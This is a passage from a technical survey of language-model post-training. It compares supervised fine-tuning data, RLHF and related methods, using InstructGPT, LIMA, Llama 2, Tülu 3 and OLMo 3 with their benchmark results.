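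The SFT baseline trained on 12,725 demonstrations for 16 epochs, or about 204,000 examples counting repeats. This is less than a quarter of the number used for the chosen FLAN and T0 models.

Contractors then rated the models' responses to customers' prompts. The FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt of worked examples, but lower than the SFT baseline. In direct comparisons with the SFT baseline, contractors preferred the FLAN model's response 29.8% of the time, the T0 model's 26.8%, and the final InstructGPT model's 73.4%. Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the baseline, which seems too mild for models that lost about seven comparisons in ten.

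Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that public datasets contain too narrow a range of inputs, at least of the kind that interest real users. The use-case table supports the first explanation, but they report no measurement of input diversity to support the second.

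No experiment isolates either explanation, because the demonstrations differed from the public data in several ways at once. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, so the SFT baseline had learned from the judges' own idea of a good answer. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, though not from any whose prompts were in the training data. Choosing the FLAN and T0 checkpoints by reward-model score gave those models some benefit from the contractors' preferences, but much less than the SFT baseline got from training on their writing.

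Later evidence also suggests that public task data prepares models poorly for open-ended requests. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 13B base model separately on each of twelve datasets, without RL. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with an older OpenAI model's on 805 open-ended instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Mean response length (tokens) | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Factual knowledge (MMLU) |
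|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2, a later version of FLAN | 100,000 | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Dolly, written by people | 15,011 | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 |
| ShareGPT, conversations that chatbot users shared | 168,864 | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

Dolly is the closest of the three to the InstructGPT demonstrations in size and origin. It beat Flan V2 on open-ended instructions with about a seventh as many examples, but did worse on factual knowledge. Response length accounts for some of the differences in win rate, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly favoured long and varied responses. Length is less likely to explain the InstructGPT result, because the demonstrations on contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, not much more than the responses in Flan V2.

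Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the broadest instruction-following model would combine both types of data. Wang and colleagues found that training on a mixture of human-written data, public tasks and responses from OpenAI's models gave the best average score across six tests, although training on ShareGPT alone gave better results on open-ended instructions.

### Sixteen epochs and the reward-model score

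Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first. Developers usually stop at that point because the model has started to memorise its training examples, but here the reward-model score and human ratings both kept improving. They chose the final SFT models by reward-model score, which they found predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

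They don't explain why the loss and the ratings disagree. One likely reason is that the loss measures the probability of a particular demonstration, while raters judge whatever the model writes. Suppose a question has two equally good answers. Early in training, the model gives each a probability of 0.35 and gives bad answers 0.30 in total. Later it gives the good answers 0.95 and 0.03, and bad answers 0.02 in total. The chance of a good answer has risen from 70% to 98%. But if the held-out demonstrations are split evenly between the two good answers, the average loss has also risen, from 1.05 to 1.78.

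The later model in this example is better to give to users, but not clearly better as a starting point for RL. It is now about 32 times less likely to produce one good answer than the other, so RL would rarely sample the less likely answer, and a KL penalty would favour keeping the imbalance. A high reward-model score is therefore not enough to show that an SFT checkpoint is a good starting policy, and later researchers tested this directly.

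### The model that started the RL

Ouyang and colleagues started RL for InstructGPT from a separate model trained for that purpose, not from the 16-epoch model. They describe this separate model in their appendix, but in the main text they say only that they fine-tuned the SFT model with PPO.

| | Reported SFT baseline | RL starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs on the demonstrations | 16 | 2 |
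| Pretraining text mixed in | None reported | 10% |
| Basis for selection | Reward-model score | Low loss on held-out demonstrations and pretraining text |
| Use | Comparison with other models | Start of RL and reference for the KL penalty |

The checkpoint chosen by reward-model score was therefore the baseline in the published comparisons, but RL started from a different model. So InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT baseline doesn't measure how much RL improved on its starting policy.

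The researchers tried several versions of the starting policy, trained for one or two epochs on the demonstrations with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. After RL, only the 10% mixture stood out in human ratings, and the researchers describe the results as not very sensitive to these choices. But all the versions used the same demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the content of the SFT data matters.

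InstructGPT set β to 0.02, a weak penalty on the reward model's scale. A reward advantage of 0.1 means people would prefer a response only about 52.5% of the time, yet at the optimum it multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 148. Even this weak penalty helped, as human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Training covered 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, which probably left the policy well short of the theoretical optimum.

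### PPO-ptx

RL with PPO made the model better at customers' requests but worse at several public NLP tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable models without the alignment training. Their remedy was PPO-ptx, which adds another term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

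Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The term rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text, just as pretraining does, and γ sets the strength of that reward. The researchers used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining passages for every response in RL. Unless they say otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models.

The table gives scores for the largest models when the prompt includes worked examples. Higher is better on every test.

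| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses, though performance on translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's. Contractors' preferences barely changed. The extra term doubled the training time.

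A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as the pretraining term. On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers removed the pretraining term, measured the KL penalty from GPT-3, and raised β to as much as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty covers only the policy's responses to customers' prompts. It does not directly affect how the model handles a reading-comprehension passage, whereas the pretraining term covers a wide range of other text.

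This result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor* (2025), which reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. If that held for InstructGPT, a very large β should have prevented most of the losses. But some of the paper's evidence comes from a small network that learned to classify images of digits and clothing, where every image has a known label, so the rule may not carry over to a learned reward.

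*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and attributes this to training on the model's own responses rather than to the KL penalty. InstructGPT doesn't clearly follow that pattern either. The PPO model scored below the SFT baseline on three of the four tests in the table, but it had also been through SFT, so this is not a clean comparison of SFT with RL.

### No RLHF run from FLAN or T0

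The comparison with FLAN and T0 shows that the composition of SFT data matters to users, but Ouyang and colleagues report no RLHF run that started from either model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the advantage persists after RLHF.

RL might have closed much of the gap. With graded rewards, a policy that began with curt answers could have improved gradually, and a β of 0.02 would have done little to prevent that. But a model trained mainly on labels and short answers might rarely write a good story for RL to reinforce, and the reward model might have scored its unfamiliar responses less reliably.

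An earlier OpenAI project did start RL from supervised policies of different strength. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes 6-billion-parameter models trained to summarise book passages, with rewards based on human preferences. SFT on 5,000 demonstrations followed by RL on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, RL clearly beat SFT on 20,000 demonstrations. The researchers concluded that RL makes better use of human data than further SFT once the policy reaches a certain quality. But the run with the stronger starting policy also had twice as many comparisons, so its advantage may have come partly from a better reward model.

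## LIMA and Llama 2: small, curated sets of conversations

In 2023, two projects at Meta relied on small, carefully chosen SFT sets, after InstructGPT's demonstrations had produced a better model than a million public examples. LIMA used 1,000 examples and no RL. Llama 2-Chat used 27,540, followed by RL based on more than a million human comparisons. Both models are long obsolete, but they matter because they popularised the idea that SFT mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. If that is right, a modest SFT set is enough before RL.

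### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these examples:

| Source | Examples | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
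| Natural Instructions, a public set of NLP tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but hold about half of the response tokens.

The researchers wanted varied prompts and uniform responses. They took highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters from Stack Exchange and removed any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit posts by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. The answers they wrote themselves usually acknowledged the question before answering it, which improved results in early experiments. Thirteen prompts were requests for something harmful, and the responses to these were partial or full refusals.

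Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts led to some shared assumptions.

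### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6.

- **Quality.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about 0.5 points higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored significantly higher than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sources also differ in other ways, as the researchers point out.
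- **Quantity.** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data by up to 16 times brought no improvement.

The quantity test is narrow because all the extra examples came from one source and ChatGPT graded responses on how helpful they seemed. A model could get better at solving hard problems without its grade changing much.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples are all single-turn, and in six of ten live conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another twenty from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new version from the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. The size of the gain is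 less certain, because it was measured on ten conversations and the researchers labelled the responses themselves.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do during pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and inferred from it that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

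If the hypothesis is right and SFT mostly selects a format, two SFT models built from the same base model should be able to solve much the same problems once both have a suitable format, and they should reach similar results after RL. LIMA didn't test this because it involved no RL.

### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta's researchers started with public instruction data but found much of it too poor and too uniform for dialogue. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that results were notably better when they set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand written by hired annotators. Each annotator wrote both the prompt and the response. One prompt was a request for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements.

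The Llama 2 team stopped at 27,540 examples after comparing 180 human-written responses with samples from the SFT model. The model's responses were often about as good, so the team moved annotators from writing responses to comparing them. They also preferred comparisons because annotators vary in skill, so SFT trains the model to imitate bad responses along with good ones, and because people can recognise better responses than they can write.

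This reasoning is plausible, but 180 examples is a small check, and the paper doesn't report a run with more demonstrations. The check shows that the model had caught up with many of its annotators, but better demonstrations might still have helped.

Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta used these comparisons, along with some public preference data, to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which supplied the rewards for Llama 2-Chat's RL.

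### Rejection sampling, then PPO

The researchers trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They collected comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new version they gathered some comparisons of the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate.

Until V4, rejection sampling was the only RL method. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. They trained the smaller models on these same responses. After V4, they added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint, with β set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

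Rejection sampling is SFT on demonstrations that the model generates and the reward model selects. So Meta continued SFT after it stopped buying demonstrations, and by the time PPO began, the starting policy had learned from several rounds of the model's best responses. Llama 2-Chat is therefore weak evidence that 27,540 demonstrations alone make a good starting point for PPO.

The method also depends on variety in the model's responses. *Llama 2* reports that the gap between the best and the median reward, which is the potential gain from rejection sampling, widens as the model samples more responses per prompt. But when the researchers trained V3 only on samples from V2, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions.

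In human comparisons on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5%. None of the prompts tested coding or reasoning, the areas where the main objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis arise.

### Style without ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading human ratings can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

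The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31. Format may explain some of this drop, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty response can fail even when it contains the right fact. But scores on tests of coding and general knowledge didn't improve either.

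Training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the same model's score to 27, so SFT can improve performance on a task that the data covers closely. Gudibande and colleagues still agree with the LIMA researchers that most capability comes from pretraining. Their result weakens LIMA's evidence more than its hypothesis, because raters who reward style can't tell whether a small SFT set has produced a capable model or only a fluent one.

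Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the hypothesis directly. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, doubling a score would take 16 times as much data. Further gains therefore take more and more data, but they don't stop after a few hundred examples.

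The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's dataset and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to those problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time.

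These results contradict the claim that a small set of examples is enough for reasoning. They don't show whether SFT creates new ability, because more examples might just make the base model use an existing ability more reliably. Comparing pass@k for the base and SFT models would help distinguish these explanations. If the base model solves the same problems when given many attempts, SFT has mainly made success more frequent.

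Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), adding only the superficial part of alignment to a 7-billion-parameter base model cut its toxicity score to zero but raised its accuracy on school mathematics only from about 4% to 14%, short of the fully aligned model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) redefines the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance using the pretrained model. Pretraining makes strong performance possible, but the program needed to reach it may take megabytes or gigabytes, whereas after post-training less than a kilobyte can be enough. This matters for RL because it can use only the abilities that appear in the policy's samples.

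### Dividing a fixed data budget

If SFT mainly teaches format, developers should spend a small part of their budget on demonstrations and most of it on preference data. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested this in *Balancing the Budget* with more than 1,000 training runs. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

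For each task they used a total of between 100 and 20,000 training examples. They assigned 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of these to SFT and used the rest as preference data for DPO. People provided the preferences for summarisation, while those for instruction following and mathematics were synthetic.

Using all the data for SFT worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 examples. With more examples, performance generally improved as the share of preference data grew, as long as some SFT data remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT.

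Removing SFT entirely hurt performance, most clearly in mathematics. Using 1,000 or fewer of 10,000 total examples for SFT improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20% over DPO alone. Adding SFT improved instruction following more gradually. In mathematics, even the best split gave only a modest gain over SFT alone, so preference data was a useful addition to demonstrations there but not a replacement for them.

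If a budget is counted in examples, a demonstration and a comparison are treated as costing the same. With GPT-4o, the synthetic mathematics data cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, which strengthens the case for comparisons. When the researchers varied the cost ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, a large SFT share was worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers leave RL with a reward model to future work.

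### Does SFT free later training to work on substance?

In a summary of both of his papers, Raghavendra says a little SFT helps because each preference example carries a weak signal. A model that already writes in the right style can use this signal to become more accurate without moving far from the reference policy. Without SFT, training has to use the signal to change the style first.

Some of the evidence supports this. Raghavendra and colleagues checked 50 GSM8K responses by hand and found that the base model often gave a bare answer, even when told to work step by step. DPO on 10,000 examples encouraged some intermediate steps but did not teach the exact format or meaningfully improve accuracy. Moving a tenth of those examples from DPO to SFT fixed the format and raised accuracy substantially.

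The KL part of the explanation is weaker. If the KL penalty for departing from the base model's style were the main obstacle, lowering β should have removed much of it, but doing so improved mathematics only slightly. The explanation may instead lie in DPO's loss, which only compares two responses, so a pair in which both are laid out step by step provides almost no signal in favour of that layout. If so, the preference data contains little information about format, rather than being used up on teaching it, whereas SFT teaches the format directly.

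The budget study also doesn't separate format from substance, because its SFT examples contained worked solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separated them by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters, on examples with the right format and wrong content. One example adds 655 and 115 and gets 26. They then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, using answers that a program can check.

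| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (pass@2) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 short sums, all correct | 60.93% |
| 8 short sums, all wrong | 69.30% |

The benefit of the eight wrong sums must come from their format, since they can't have taught the model to reason. The researchers also inserted errors into the GSM8K solutions. With SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%. After GRPO, the average stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the result with correct solutions.

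The ranking in the table is less certain than the gap between some SFT and none. There is no good reason for wrong sums to beat correct ones by eight points, so part of that difference is probably variation between runs. Still, nearly all the models first trained on 8 to 256 short sums finished ahead of every model first trained on GSM8K solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on detailed solutions left RL with less room to explore.

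The size of the benefit also depends on the scoring. The test accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, so a model could reason correctly and still fail. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained without SFT solved 80.1%, less than 10 points below the others. SFT had mostly made correct, properly formatted answers more reliable. These results come from one small model on one set of school problems, and that model could already solve about 22% of them in a single attempt.

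Format and substance are harder to separate when the reward comes from human preferences. A checker gives no extra reward for style once the answer is in the required form, but raters may keep rewarding a more pleasant style indefinitely. This preference can be strong even for mathematics, where GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model although it was much less accurate. An RLHF policy that starts from a well-formatted SFT model can therefore still raise its reward by improving its style without becoming more accurate.

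## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: what a large open instruction mixture contains

Later SFT datasets were generally much larger than LIMA's 1,000 examples. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, trained its Tülu 3 models on 939,344 examples in 2024 and used more than two million for OLMo 3 in 2025. It published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for both, so outsiders can follow the SFT model through each later stage. Both recipes use preference pairs from language models, without human raters, and RL rewards mainly from automatic checkers.

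### Tülu 3's 939,344 examples

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Its SFT mixture combines 19 datasets.

| Category | Examples | Share | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | GPT-4o for 219,940; the rest came with public datasets |
| Code | 142,275 | 15.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 34,999; the rest came with a public dataset |
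| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | GPT-4 for 100,000; people for 16,872 |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% | GPT-4o for at least 50,000 |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | Answers from public task datasets, mainly FLAN v2 |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Contributors to Aya, a public multilingual dataset |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% | GPT-4o |

The data for precise instruction following contains requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a length of exactly three paragraphs. The safety data includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to discourage needless refusals.

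Language models wrote at least 46% of the responses, whereas contractors wrote all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. The 46% counts only responses that Lambert and colleagues attribute to a named model. The true share is probably higher, because they also kept existing responses from public datasets if a person or a leading model had written them.

### Collecting and generating the prompts

The researchers chose public datasets for variety, clear licences, and skills on which their previous mixture, Tülu 2, was weak. The licence requirement excluded ShareGPT because users had shared those conversations without agreeing to their use in training. ShareGPT had produced the best open-ended results in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The researchers replaced it with WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

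The researchers filled the gaps with synthetic prompts. A model asked repeatedly for a new problem tends to repeat itself, so they paired each request with one of about 250,000 short personas. A typical pair combined "create a coding problem" with the persona of a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks.

For precise instruction following, Tülu 3 started with 33 handwritten example instructions and used GPT-4o to produce more. The examples covered the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, a benchmark scored by a program. The training data therefore contains the same types of constraint as the test, though not the same prompts.

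### Decontamination and mixing

Decontamination means removing training examples that overlap with the benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark, they dropped it or deleted the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, because those examples overlapped with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

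This method catches a copied problem with new numbers, but it can miss a paraphrase. The researchers also tried comparing texts by meaning, but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. Decontamination lowered the SFT scores slightly, perhaps because leaked questions had inflated them or because it also removed some useful examples.

To set the proportions, the researchers trained a specialist model for each skill to see roughly how well a model could score on it. They then merged the specialist mixtures, added or removed datasets where the general model lagged, and cut down the largest ones. The 8B model trained on the final mixture averaged 60.1 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for the Tülu 2 mixture.

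### What each removal costs

After settling the mixture, the researchers retrained the 8B SFT model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The model trained on the full mixture scored 60.1 on average.

| Data removed | Average | Effect on the target skill | Effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) 12.4 to 7.5 | BigBench-Hard (reasoning) 67.9 to 65.6; safety 93.1 to 95.2 |
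| Safety | 58.0 | Safety 93.1 to 74.7 | HumanEval (code) 86.2 to 84.5; MATH 31.5 to 32.6 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IFEval 72.8 to 53.6; MATH 31.5 to 30.1 | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) 46.8 to 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K 76.2 to 64.1; MATH 31.5 to 23.5 | IFEval 72.8 to 70.6; BigBench-Hard 67.9 to 68.9 |

Removing one category of data mostly lowers scores on that category's own tests. Removing the safety data lowers the safety score by 18.4 points but the average of the other 11 tests by only about half a point. Removing WildChat has the broadest effect, lowering the average outside safety by about 1.5 points.

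Five SFT runs with different random seeds had averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the overall average are probably real. The researchers don't report how much scores on individual tests vary between seeds, so changes of one or two points on a single test may be noise. Each removal also reduced the total amount of training data, which could account for some of the drop. They report no runs that remove the entire code, knowledge or multilingual category.

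Removing the persona data cut the IFEval score by 19 points but barely changed the score on IFEval-OOD, which went from 17.6 to 18.0. IFEval-OOD has the same structure as IFEval but uses 52 constraints from outside the original list. The persona data had therefore taught the model IFEval's own types of constraint more than a general skill. The mathematics data transferred better. The researchers had not used DeepMind Mathematics during development, and removing the mathematics data still cut the score on it from 32.3 to 23.3.

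All these scores come from SFT models, and the researchers don't report DPO or RL results for models trained on the reduced mixtures, so later training could erase some of the differences. Removing WildChat lowered the AlpacaEval score by 4.9 points, but DPO on the full SFT model raised it by 21.1.

### From SFT to DPO and RLVR

For DPO, the researchers sampled responses to each prompt from four models, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating was the preferred one in each pair, and a randomly chosen lower-rated response was the rejected one. The 8B model trained on 271,409 pairs.

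Including responses from the SFT model in the preference data improved results after DPO. Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than prompts that were, though the best mixture contained both. Using every good prompt for SFT may therefore reduce the gain from preference training.

The DPO loss divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, with β set to 5. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 for a 50-token response and β = 0.01 for a 500-token response.

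In the last stage, RLVR with PPO, the model received a reward of 10 for a response that passed a check and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions with checkable constraints.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
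| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The 8B SFT average is slightly higher here than in the removal experiments because the paper gives two sets of scores for MMLU and BigBench-Hard.

DPO produced most of the improvement, and RLVR added a little on the skills it rewarded. The 405B model was an exception in mathematics, where DPO lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR on MATH problems alone then raised it to 67.3 in 75 training steps.

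Safety was highest right after SFT. On one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 after RLVR. But its score on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, rose from 90.4 to 93.3. One likely reason for the jailbreak losses is that GPT-4o's four ratings didn't include safety. Using the SFT model as DPO's reference was not enough to preserve a behaviour that the new training signal didn't reward.

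### RLVR from a weaker checkpoint

Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR on GSM8K from both an experimental DPO checkpoint and the weaker SFT checkpoint that preceded it. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

Both runs could reach the same reward on the training problems. At the same β, the run from the SFT checkpoint moved further from its reference, as the formula for the best policy predicts. The stronger checkpoint usually did better on the test problems, which the training reward alone would not have shown.

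This is direct evidence that a better starting policy helps, but the experiment compared starting from an SFT model with starting from the same model after DPO. It doesn't show whether better SFT data would have had the same effect. Because each run also used its own starting model as the reference, the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the reference policy.

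The runs with lower β moved further from the starting model, which usually lowered their average score across all benchmarks. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the final model's 87.6%, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. For the final 8B model, the researchers set β to 0.05 and picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval.

With a reward of 10 and β at 0.05, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{200}$. The KL penalty therefore has almost no effect on which policy is best, and how far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training. The 70B run fits this account. The paper gives its β as both 0.07 and 0.7, but even at 0.7 the optimum would multiply the odds by about 1.6 million. The KL divergence still stayed well below 1 nat, which the researchers attribute to a low learning rate.

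### How reasoning traces change the mixture

The institute applied Tülu 3's methods to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the first step, which used only permissively licensed data and extended the RLVR stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues then built separate models for reasoning and for direct answers in *Olmo 3* (2025). OLMo 3 Think generates a long chain-of-thought trace before each answer, and nearly all its SFT examples contain such a trace.

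| Category | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 Think 7B | OLMo 3 Think 7B examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.6% | 37.8% | 857,566 |
| Code | 15.1% | 29.5% | 669,354 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.2% | 15.8% | 358,915 |
| Knowledge, science and tables | 11.2% | 4.6% | 104,250 |
| Multilingual | 10.6% | 4.3% | 98,597 |
| General chat | 12.4% | 4.0% | 90,144 |
| Safety | 11.8% | 4.0% | 89,642 |

Mathematics, code and precise instruction following, the categories where a program can most easily check a response, grew from 54% of the mixture in Tülu 3 to 83% in OLMo 3. Long traces probably increase these categories' weight in the SFT loss further, since a trace can run to 32,000 tokens, whereas most Tülu 3 examples were under 2,048.

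Two open reasoning models generated most of the new traces: QwQ-32B for mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. The researchers discarded incomplete or very repetitive traces. They kept synthetic code only if it passed tests generated by GPT-4.1, and instruction-following responses only if they met every constraint. Part of the SFT stage is therefore a form of rejection sampling, in which checkers filter the demonstrations before RL begins.

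Many prompts also appear several times with different responses. The largest mathematics source has 752,997 examples but only about 47,000 distinct problems, each with 16 responses. With 16 different responses to a prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability across them, rather than giving it all to one response as it would with a single demonstration. Repeated prompts should therefore improve coverage, though Ettinger and colleagues don't test this.

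The OLMo 3 ablations added each category to a base of 100,000 reasoning examples, rather than removing it from the full mixture, and trained an earlier OLMo 2 model on the result. The effects outside the target skill were much larger than for Tülu 3. Adding persona-based instruction following raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4. It also raised MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1 and lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding safety data raised AlpacaEval from 19.0 to 33.0.

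The two results are compatible. A model trained on a narrow mixture lacks many basic habits, such as giving an answer in the requested format, and almost any new category of data can teach them. In a broad mixture, other datasets teach the same habits when one category is missing. The 12-point gain on MMLU probably comes more from a change in how the model answers than from new facts.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

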